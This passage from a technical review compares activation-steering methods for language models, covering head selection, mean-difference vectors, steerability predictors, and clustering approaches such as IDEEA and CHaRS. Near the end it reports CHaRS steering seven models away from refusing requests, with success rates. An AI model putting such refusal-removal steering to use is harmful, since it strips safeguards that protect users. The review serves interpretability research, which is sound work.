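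This ranking uses activation differences, and the causal tests came afterwards. Steering any one of the three heads strengthened the personas, though the most effective head varied by persona. In Qwen, setting high-scoring heads to zero sharply reduced the personas, while doing the same to random heads did not. Activation differences worked here, although they had been poor at identifying reasoning heads in an earlier study. This may be because Izawa and colleagues first found a layer where steering was effective, then counted only the part of each head's output that contributed to the persona direction.

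The same numerical strength can have very different effects in different places, so Izawa and colleagues tried many strengths in each place. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses for persona and coherence, both from 0 to 100. For each minimum level of coherence from 80 upwards, they took the strongest persona effect available, and then averaged these. The table gives some of the results, and higher scores are better in every column.

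| Where they steered | Adding humour, Qwen | Removing humour, Llama | Adding hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 40.7 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 94.0 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 89.1 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 100.0 | 38.5 |

At similar coherence, steering the three heads made Qwen about twice as humorous as steering the residual stream after attention. Steering the heads, which is the smaller edit, gave the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better.

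Steering a few chosen heads also worked better than steering the whole attention output, which suggests that some other heads in the layer interfered. When the researchers also steered heads that worked against the persona, Qwen's humour score fell from 60.7 to 41.1.

During residual-stream steering, scores on MMLU, a common benchmark, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the coherence score showed that the text had already become incoherent. Checking only MMLU could therefore have made a damaging edit look safe.

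The test used 20 new questions but the same five pairs of system prompts, so it does not show that the edit would work with differently worded system prompts. Izawa and colleagues also found such heads in two models with 12 and 30 billion parameters, but those heads were spread over several layers.

### What can explain the successes?

The studies differ in whether they chose heads by causal effect, steered several at once or tested them on varied prompts, so together they give only tentative support for combining these three methods. They also differ in what they compared their results with.

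| Behaviour | How the researchers chose the heads | Other heads tested for comparison | What changed in the test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Effect of leaving out each head | All heads in the same layers | System prompt, answer opening and topic |
| Multiple choice | Direct effect on the answer letters | No alternative set | Labels, separators and introduction |
| Refusal, sycophancy and verse | Effect on a whole response | Probe-chosen, random and all heads, on the original prompts only | Source and type of request |
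| Personas | Activation difference, followed by causal tests | Random heads when ablating, whole layer when steering | Questions only |

Only Sankaranarayanan and colleagues changed the selection method while keeping the number of heads the same. Their results are decent evidence that causal selection matters when the number of heads is small. In the persona study, heads chosen by activation differences also passed causal tests, so a causal ranking isn't always necessary.

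The evidence on how many heads are needed is also inconsistent. In the Qwen refusal test, steering the top 1% of causally ranked heads succeeded at most 6% of the time, while steering the top 3% reached 80%. Yet in a model half the size, a single head could noticeably strengthen a persona. The behaviours, edits and scoring methods all differed, so neither result can be used to predict how many heads are needed elsewhere.

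Choosing attention heads on varied prompts might make an edit work better, because a head that responds to only one template would rank lower. Merely testing the edit on varied prompts can't improve it. Izawa and colleagues used five pairs of system prompts to find their three heads, but did not check whether one pair would have led to the same ones.

A direct test would compare equally large sets of heads chosen by patching, by probe and at random. The heads would be chosen on one prompt style and tested on another, with the intervention strength tuned separately for each set. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues already had the heads and the new datasets for most of this test.

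## One steering direction for every prompt

Researchers can shift the whole residual stream at one layer along a mean-difference direction instead of choosing neurons or heads. This avoids the risk of picking the wrong components, but the direction still comes from activations on a particular set of prompts. Averaging over those prompts helps only if the behaviour appears in roughly the same direction on most of them.

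### Forty datasets under changed prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first systematic test of whether such directions still work when the prompt changes. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to 40 datasets, most of which consist of questions that a language model wrote to measure traits such as narcissism or power-seeking. Each question offers two answers, A and B, and in many datasets one is "Yes" and the other "No". They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat.

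For each question, they computed

m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They steered at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and plotted the average m against the multiplier. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting line. With a slope of 2, each extra unit of multiplier raises m by 2, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the target.

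They then added a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. This sentence either replaced the usual system prompt or came before the question. In two of the four tests, they took the direction from the ordinary prompt and applied it after an encouraging or discouraging sentence from the user. In the other two, they took it from a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it to a user prompt that did the opposite. They gave all the directions for a dataset the same length, so none could do better just by being longer.

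If steering worked well on a dataset with the original prompts, it usually also worked well with the changed ones (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). But steerability was lower on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. Directions transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues see this as a problem, because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

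These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The changed prompts differed from the originals by one sentence and kept the same two-option layout, so the results provide little evidence about free text or a new answer format.

More seriously, steering moved almost half of the inputs in several datasets away from the target, even when the prompts did not change. Some of these datasets had two clusters of inputs, one with positive slopes and one with negative, so the average slope described neither well.

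The answer labels are again part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter went with the target answer, but steering still worked better for some labels than for others. Steering towards B was easier than towards A on one dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, while the reverse was true on one about self-awareness. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No".

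This could push half of the inputs the wrong way. Suppose each unit of steering raises the target answer by 0.5 relative to the other, but also raises A relative to B by 0.8 on every question. The slope is then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 when the target is A, and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 when it is B. With equal numbers of each, the average slope is 0.5, which looks like moderate success. Balancing the letters removes any constant difference between them from the mean, but the resulting direction may still affect their logits. Gao and colleagues' tests with relabelled answers would detect this. Label effects explained much of the variation in some of the 40 datasets and little in others.

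The datasets that were easy to steer in one model were largely easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. By contrast, Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern across models and tasks with function vectors. The results may differ because Tan's datasets all use much the same format. A dataset's steerability can also depend on the quality of its questions, so a low score does not show that the behaviour itself is hard to steer.

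### Seven ways to write the fitting prompts

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, changed the prompts used to compute the direction and kept the test prompts the same. They used 36 of the same kind of dataset and the same Llama model. Their fitting prompts combined up to three ingredients:

- the answer letter, already filled in;
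- an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour;
- five worked examples that show or avoid it.

Combining the ingredients, with at least one in each prompt, gives seven prompt types. The researchers recorded the activation at the letter if it was filled in, and otherwise just before the model answered. Without a filled-in letter, the two prompts in a pair differed only in their instruction or examples.

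All seven types of fitting prompt moved the average answer towards the target, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the type, steering moved the answer the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test inputs. Across datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%, so the behaviour being steered mattered more than the fitting prompt.

The directions often differed greatly between prompt types. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Random variation between samples can't explain this, because directions from different large samples of the same prompt type had a similarity above 0.99. Braun and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from where the recording was made, because the model is choosing an answer before the letter but is already predicting what comes next at the letter.

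Two different directions can steer equally well. Suppose only one direction in the residual stream affects the answer, and two steering vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.5 along it. If the remaining parts of the two vectors are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but they change the answer by the same amount. This would fit Nadaf's finding that the similarity between two templates' vectors is a poor predictor of how well they transfer.

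The directions might instead work in different ways and happen to have similar average effects. In that case, they could fail on different prompts. Testing all seven on several new prompt styles would help tell these explanations apart, but Braun and colleagues used only one test format.

### Agreement between activation differences

Since behaviours differ so much in how reliably they steer, it would be useful to know in advance which ones will work. Braun and colleagues checked whether the activation differences for a behaviour point the same way. If Δᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and v is the mean of all N differences, then

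agreement = (1/N) · Σ (Δᵢ · v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

This is the average cosine similarity between each activation difference and the steering direction v. It is 1 if every difference points the same way, and lower if they are scattered or partly cancel in the mean. Agreement depends on how the examples are paired, although v does not, as Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the study. Pairing the positive and negative examples differently changes the individual differences, but leaves the average of each set, and therefore v, unchanged.

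In the six datasets where steering worked best, most differences pointed in a similar direction to v. In the six where it worked worst, the differences were more scattered, and some were at right angles to v. Across all the datasets, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer inputs the wrong way when agreement was higher.

A second measure asks how far the positive and negative activations overlap along the steering direction:

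d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along v, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering also worked better on datasets with a higher d′.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single linear direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and badly written questions could also lower both measures.

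High agreement can be misleading, because any difference in answer letter or layout that always accompanies the behaviour would also raise it.

### Does separation predict steering?

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 concern personas, five truthfulness and seven safety. Besides agreement, they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

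SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

The total variance is the sum of the variances in every dimension. If v has length 4 and the two total variances add up to 8, the ratio is 4²/8 = 2. If they add up to 80, the ratio is 0.2, even though the average difference is the same.

The table gives correlations with steerability, which Bhattarai and Alhanai measured as a slope, as Tan and colleagues had done. The last two columns cover only the persona datasets and show the effect of leaving out the variances.

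| Model | Agreement, all datasets | SNR, all datasets | SNR, personas | ‖v‖² alone, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Each data point is one dataset at one layer, so the correlations could partly reflect layers where steering and separation are both poor for every dataset. Adjusting for the layer lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.57–0.78 for agreement and 0.64–0.79 for SNR.

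Some of the correlation with SNR may be automatic, because a longer v gives a stronger push at the same multiplier and the length of v is also part of the ratio. But agreement doesn't depend on the length of v and does almost as well, so length can't explain all of the correlation.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations containing a known direction mixed with others. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the known direction. This suggests that these measures reflect how well averaging recovers the right direction. But they built a single right direction into the data, so the experiment cannot show that real behaviours have one.

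Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. Separation predicted the average score no better than chance (correlation −0.045).

| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
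|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, from three families | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Behaviours | Personas, truthfulness and safety | Personas, personality, misalignment, formatting and public figures |
| Separation | Agreement, and mean difference relative to spread | Mean difference, with no adjustment for spread |
| Outcome | Change in answer logits as the multiplier rises | Trait score of the steered free-text answer |
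| Data points | Each dataset at each layer | Each behaviour at layer 15 |
| Correlation | 0.63 to 0.82 | −0.045 |

The lack of adjustment for spread could explain much of the disagreement. In the same Llama model, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of −0.03 when they used only the squared length of v, and 0.70 when they divided it by the variances. Their result for length alone does not fully match Bas and Novak's, however, because they found a rank correlation of 0.49 and Bas and Novak found −0.122. Bas and Novak also describe separation in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference in the trait scores of the fitting examples. If they used the trait scores, they tested a different kind of predictor.

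The outcome measures also differ. A slope measures how much steering changes the model, whereas a final trait score also includes the model's unsteered behaviour. Large separations may even have lowered a behaviour's trait score in free text. Bas and Novak found that trait scores rose and then fell as steering strength increased, and a longer direction may exceed the best strength at a lower multiplier.

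Agreement and SNR therefore look like useful checks before steering multiple-choice answers. Applying them to Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours would show whether they also predict how well free-text steering works. Neither study tested whether these measures predict success on reworded prompts.

### Comparing steering with prompting

Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the same model which role to play. Steering did slightly better on personality traits, with an average trait score of 90.8 against 87.9, but much worse on public figures, with 51.4 against 89.1. The steered answers were also less relevant to the question, scoring 44.0 against about 80 for the prompting baselines.

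In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods edit activations, two use prompts and two retrain the model's weights. The main prompting method uses another language model to write an instruction for each concept, then puts that instruction before the user's request.

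The main effect is a score from 0 to 2 for how clearly an answer expresses the concept. For side effects, Yang and colleagues averaged the losses on eleven measures, including fluency, relevance, mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and safety. A combined side effect of 0.10 means the model lost, on average, 10% of a measure's range.

Some activation methods expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method, but all of those also caused greater side effects. A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts its strength to each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 points in the larger model, with a combined side effect of 0.12. Activation steering is therefore still an option for someone who wants a stronger effect than prompting gives and can accept greater side effects.

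The result depends little on giving the eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When the weights focused on a few measures, the share fell to 88.6% in the smaller model and 92.1% in the larger one.

But the comparison may be unfair to the plain mean-difference direction, because Yang and colleagues applied it at layer 20 in both models, whereas Tan and colleagues had found that layer 14 worked best for many datasets in the smaller one. Selecting individual dimensions did not solve the problem either. In the smaller model, Feng and colleagues' method improved the overall score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression, relevance and fluency. However, this version used only the top ten dimensions, while Feng and colleagues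 had allowed up to 100.

Yang and colleagues also kept each method's strength fixed and changed the language of the requests from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The table gives results for the smaller model, with the four new languages averaged. In FLAS, a separate network generates the edit from a description of the concept. The last column shows how much of the gain in the overall score remained.

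| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, new languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, new languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompting method | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

The mean-difference direction induced the concept just as strongly in the new languages as in English. But the loss of relevance more than doubled, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. The transfer would have looked complete in a test that scored only the target concept.

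## Several steering directions found by clustering

When the activation differences for a behaviour point in very different directions, their mean may suit few of the prompts. Some researchers therefore cluster the activations and keep one steering direction per cluster. The edit can then differ from prompt to prompt, but the method has to choose a direction for each new prompt and can choose the wrong one.

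### How an average can cancel

Four contrast pairs might have activation differences, in two dimensions, of (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3). Their mean is (1, 0), because the second coordinate cancels out even though it is larger in magnitude than the first in every pair. The mean has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each difference, which is also the dataset's score on the agreement measure. Braun and colleagues found that this score is higher for behaviours that steer reliably.

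K-means, the standard clustering algorithm, starts with k trial centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2, it would recover (1, 3) and (1, −3) exactly.

But a new prompt comes with one activation, not a difference between two, so the method has to guess which cluster the prompt belongs to. If it guesses wrongly, it pushes a prompt whose own difference is (1, 3) along (1, −3), and the cosine between those two is −0.8. If it guesses correctly for a share p of the prompts, the average cosine is

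p − 0.8 · (1 − p) = 1.8p − 0.8

This beats the plain mean's 0.32 only if p is above 0.62. A method that is correct 55% of the time would average 0.19, which is worse than not clustering.

### What to cluster

Researchers can cluster the activation differences, as in this example, or cluster the positive and negative activations separately and then pair the cluster centres. Clustering the differences requires contrast pairs and groups prompts by how the behaviour changes their activations. Clustering separately also works on unpaired text, but it groups prompts by the activations themselves, which may depend mostly on topic.

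Suppose honesty shifts every activation by (1, 3), and before the shift, questions about cooking lie near (0, 0) and questions about law near (20, 0). Clustering the differences between activations before and after the shift would show that one direction is enough. Clustering the two sets of activations separately would find a cooking group and a law group in each. Pairing the groups by topic gives (1, 3) both times, so clustering adds nothing. If cooking is paired with law instead, the directions are (21, 3) and (−19, 3), which mostly move activations from one topic to the other.

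### Clustering the differences

Two studies cluster the differences, but neither assigns each prompt to a single cluster, so they don't directly test the method in the first example.

Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, tried to improve mathematical reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. For each training problem, they subtracted the activation on a neutral prompt from the activation on the same prompt with "Let's think step by step" added. They ran k-means on these differences and called the centres μⱼ "prototypes". For a new prompt with activation h, they computed

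h′ = h + α · Σ (h · μⱼ / ‖μⱼ‖²) μⱼ

Each term in the sum is the part of h that lies along one prototype, so prototypes that match the prompt contribute more. The edit applies only at the first generated token.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of word problems. Kayan and Zhang computed the prototypes from the first two prompt styles and also tested them on a third, which discouraged step-by-step reasoning.

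| Problems and prompt style | Unsteered | Mean difference | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, step by step | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| GSM8K, neutral | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| GSM8K, step by step discouraged | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| AQuA-RAT, step by step | 49% | 50% | 53% |
| AQuA-RAT, neutral | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| AQuA-RAT, step by step discouraged | 29% | 30% | 31% |

The prototypes did better than the single direction in all six rows, by one to four percentage points. The gain was no larger in the new prompt style, where the single direction also helped, so the results don't suggest that clustering made the edit more robust to wording.

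The gain probably did not come from preventing cancellation either. Kayan and Zhang's prototypes were only 8 to 22 degrees apart, whereas the two centres in the first example are 143 degrees apart. Even 22 degrees apart, two prototypes of equal length each have a cosine of 0.98 with their average, so averaging them causes almost no cancellation.

The formula also changes the size of the edit from prompt to prompt, which may explain the gain. Oddly, replacing μⱼ with −μⱼ leaves the edit unchanged. The edit therefore strengthens h's existing component along each prototype, and if h points away from step-by-step reasoning, the edit pushes it further away.

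Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, applied clustering to truthfulness. For each TruthfulQA question, they subtracted the average activation on false answers from the average on true ones, then ran k-means on the results. Their method, ACT, trains separate probes for each cluster, chooses heads by the accuracy of those probes, and edits each head by

a′ = a + α · Σ (1 − p_c(a) + β) · v_c

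p_c(a) is the cluster c probe's estimate of how truthful the activation already is, v_c is that cluster's direction, and β is a constant. The edit adds the directions of all the clusters that selected the head, with more weight on those whose probes score the activation as less truthful. If two clusters with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) had the same weight, the sum would point along (1, 0) again, so ACT can avoid this cancellation only when the probes give different estimates.

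In LLaMA-7B, the combined score for truthful and informative answers was 23.1% without steering, 29.9% with single-direction head steering and 42.3% with ACT. ACT also raised the score in five other models, for example from 48.6% to 65.5% in Llama 2 Chat. The 142% improvement for LLaMA reported in the abstract is for truthfulness alone, which rose from 24.0% to 58.0%, while the combined score rose by 83%.

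These gains could come from the clusters or from the varying strength, because the single-direction baseline had neither. ACT and the single direction had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy (28.8% and 28.7%), so ACT's advantage was limited to written answers.

### IDEEA, step by step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed ACT, based *IDEEA* on inference-time intervention. They kept that method's edit formula and its selection of heads by probe accuracy, and changed only the direction. IDEEA clusters the positive and negative activations separately and chooses one direction for each prompt.

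1. For each head, k-means sorts the positive activations into a number of clusters, from two to six, and sorts the negative activations into the same number.
2. The method pairs each negative centre with one positive centre and subtracts to get one direction per pair. Six clusters allow 720 pairings. The method tries them all and keeps the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity with each other.
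3. At each generated token, each selected head picks one of its directions. The alignment variant picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the head's current activation. The nearest-centre variant finds the closest of all the positive and negative centres and uses the direction attached to it.
4. The method then applies the usual head edit along the chosen direction.

The pairing rule in step 2 assumes that the directions for one concept roughly agree. This can bring back the average that clustering was meant to replace. Suppose the negative centres are (0, 0) and (0, 3), and the true differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The positive centres are then (1, 3) and (1, 0). The differences for the true pairs have a cosine of −0.8. The other pairing gives (1, 0) twice, with a cosine of 1, so IDEEA would use it and steer both groups along the plain mean. If the second negative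 centre were at (0, 30) and the true differences stayed the same, the rule would select the true pairs.

### IDEEA on truthfulness

Wang and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA. Their main score is again the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative answers. They compared IDEEA with steering attention heads along a single direction, with adding a mean difference to the whole residual stream at one layer, and with SEA (spectral editing of activations).

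In the last few layers, SEA multiplies the residual stream by matrices instead of adding a vector. The matrices keep the components that vary together with activations on positive examples and remove those that vary together with activations on negative ones. They are the same for every prompt, but the change they make depends on the activation, so SEA is not limited to one direction even though it uses no clusters.

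The table gives the scores in per cent. All columns except the last use cross-validation, in which the researchers tuned the settings on four-fifths of the test questions and scored on the rest. For the last column, they tuned and scored on the same questions, which changed scores by 0.7 points on average and 3.8 at most.

| Model | Unsteered | One direction, heads | Mean difference, whole layer | SEA | IDEEA, alignment | IDEEA, nearest centre |
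|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 57.2 | 52.9 |

The alignment variant of IDEEA improved all six models, while single-direction head steering improved four. Relative to the unsteered score, the average gains were 34.2% for the alignment variant, 28.5% for the nearest-centre variant under cross-validation, 17.4% for SEA, 16.2% for single-direction head steering and 10.8% for the mean difference. Steering with sparse autoencoder features, which were available for three of the models, lowered the score in all three.

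The smallest model strongly affects these averages because its score doubled from a very low base. Without it, the average gain is about 19.9% for the alignment variant, 21.4% for SEA and 6.2% for single-direction head steering. IDEEA therefore clearly improves on the method it modifies, but not on SEA.

Neither way of choosing a direction is consistently better. When both variants were tuned and scored on the same questions, each scored higher than the other on three models. The best number of clusters also varied between models, and on three of the models the alignment variant did best with two clusters.

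Steering heads with a single direction made Llama 2 and Llama 3 less informative, but not by making them refuse more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single direction tends to push models into refusing, and that choosing a direction for each prompt avoids this. As an example, they write that head steering raised Llama 2's refusal rate, but in their figures refusals fell from 36.5% of answers to 30.6%, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. In Llama 3, the other model that head steering made worse, refusals fell from 18.7% to 0.3% while uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%.

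They also plotted the activations of individual heads. In one Llama 2 head, the positive activations formed several groups. Shifting all the negative activations in one direction covered only part of the area occupied by the positive ones, while shifting two clusters separately covered more. This shows that using different directions can help, although two shifts can usually match a spread-out target better than one. The other plots cover the three heads per model where the two methods differed most, so they don't show a typical head.

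### Three other tasks

The remaining tests used only the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the dictator game, the model chose between two ways of splitting money with an anonymous partner. Wang and colleagues steered it towards four traits: competitiveness, dislike of inequality, self-interest and concern for total welfare. A regression on the model's choices gave a coefficient for each trait, and the table shows the average of the four coefficients.

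In the political test, the researchers gave the model left-leaning opinions and measured how often it turned them into right-leaning ones. In the toxicity test, they computed directions from one collection of safe and unsafe responses, then measured how often the model answered safely when given malicious prompts from a different collection.

| Method | Dictator game, average coefficient | Political test | Toxicity test |
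|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.25 | 12.0% | 74.0% |
| One direction, heads | 0.51 | 36.6% | 79.1% |
| Mean difference, whole layer | 0.51 | 45.6% | 77.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.29 | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| SEA | 0.36 | 12.4% | 78.7% |
| IDEEA, alignment | 0.54 | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| IDEEA, nearest centre | 0.55 | 46.2% | 84.7% |

The two IDEEA variants did slightly better than the single direction in the dictator game. The paper instead reports average percentage gains of 292% for the nearest-centre variant, 269% for the single direction and 262% for the alignment variant. Those figures depend heavily on two traits whose unsteered coefficients were below 0.09. The researchers also used the same responses for tuning and scoring in this test. Naming the desired persona in the system prompt gave an average of 0.53, about as good as IDEEA, and describing how the persona makes decisions gave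 0.73.

The dictator game is still a useful test of transfer, because the directions came from written answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to share notes with classmates, while in the game the model had to choose between sums of money. The directions worked there too, but the single direction transferred almost as well.

In the political test, the alignment variant scored highest, but its lead over the mean difference was smaller than the reported uncertainty in its score. In the toxicity test, it did no better than the single direction. The nearest-centre variant did better than both, but scored seven points lower than a single sparse autoencoder feature.

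### What happens when the pairing is wrong

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of IDEEA to see which mattered. In one version, they dropped the fixed pairing, so each head subtracted its nearest negative centre from its nearest positive one. In another, they also used an automatic measure of cluster quality to choose the number of clusters on each side.

| Version | Average TruthfulQA score over six models |
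|---|---|
| One direction, heads | 66.4% |
| Nearest centres, automatic number of clusters | 66.1% |
| Nearest centres, no fixed pairing | 70.1% |
| IDEEA, nearest centre | about 73.4% |
| IDEEA, alignment | 75.2% |

Without the fixed pairing, clustering still beat a single direction, but by only about half as much as the full nearest-centre variant did. When the number of clusters was also chosen automatically, the advantage disappeared. The fixed pairing favours directions that agree, so its part of the gain probably does not come from separating directions that would otherwise cancel.

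Wang and colleagues did not test a further control in which one of IDEEA's paired directions is picked at random for each prompt. If random choice worked as well as the alignment and nearest-centre rules, matching directions to prompts would not be the reason for the gain.

### Blending directions instead of choosing one

When a method steers with only one cluster's direction, choosing the wrong cluster means applying the wrong direction in full. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) blends the directions instead. Its method, CHaRS, also clusters the two sets of activations separately, but pairs the centres by optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible.

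Call the starting centres aᵢ and the target centres bⱼ. Optimal transport finds a table of shares Pᵢⱼ, which gives how much of starting cluster i should move to target cluster j. It keeps the total squared distance small while respecting the sizes of the clusters. An extra term spreads the shares out, so one cluster can move partly to several others. CHaRS then shifts an activation x by

shift(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ(x) · (bⱼ − aᵢ)

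where wᵢⱼ(x) is proportional to Pᵢⱼ · exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) and the weights add up to 1. The exponential gives more weight to nearby starting centres, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With one cluster on each side, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean difference.

Suppose the pairs are correct and the two directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Blending them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a shift of (1, 2.4), which has a cosine of 0.997 with (1, 3). If the prompt's cluster is unclear and each direction gets a weight of 0.5, the shift is (1, 0), the plain mean used in the ordinary edit. Blending therefore pushes a prompt the wrong way only when the method gives most of the weight to the wrong cluster.

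CHaRS can still pair the centres wrongly. In the earlier example with negative centres at (0, 0) and (0, 3), the shortest way to move them onto (1, 3) and (1, 0) is to shift both by (1, 0), as IDEEA would. This is a mistake only if the positive and negative texts have something else in common, because otherwise there are no true pairs to recover.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They compared it with Linear-AcT, which learns a scaling and a shift for the activations. They applied both methods to one layer after another. The table shows toxicity, as judged by a language model, and accuracy on MMLU.

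| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, Linear-AcT | Toxicity, CHaRS | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, Linear-AcT | MMLU, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

CHaRS reduced toxicity the most in all three models, although its advantage over Linear-AcT in Gemma is within the variation between runs. The paper claims that CHaRS does not reduce general ability, but MMLU accuracy fell slightly more with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT in every model. CHaRS also made each model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

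A variant that keeps only the main ways the cluster directions differ from their mean reduced toxicity further on the same measure, to 3.5%, 4.5% and 4.4%. The smaller differences between cluster directions may therefore be mostly noise.

CHaRS also worked in FLUX.1, a model that generates images. Abdullaev and colleagues used it to steer FLUX.1 towards two visual styles and asked 44 people to compare the results with Linear-AcT's. Participants preferred the style of the CHaRS images in 54% of cyberpunk comparisons and 79% of sketch comparisons, and also thought the CHaRS images matched the original captions better.

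In a third set of tests, they steered seven language models away from refusing requests. When both methods added a vector, CHaRS succeeded more often than a single direction in every model, by one to seven percentage points, or one to seven extra successes on 104 test prompts. The effect of the number of clusters was hard to predict. The best result came with 15 clusters in one Qwen model and 5 in another. Part of CHaRS's small advantage may come from choosing the best number of clusters.

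In these tests, a poor pairing of cluster centres could also greatly reduce the success rate. With five clusters in Qwen 2.5 7B, pairing by optimal transport succeeded 95% of the time, against 91% for a single direction. Pairing each centre with its nearest neighbour lowered this to 77%, and pairing every starting centre equally with every target centre lowered it to 42%. Equal pairing moves each starting cluster towards the average of all the target centres, which removes the distinction between targets. Choosing a better number of clusters raised nearest-neighbour pairing to 94% and equal pairing to 88%, so equal pairing never matched the single direction.

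### Curved paths instead of clusters

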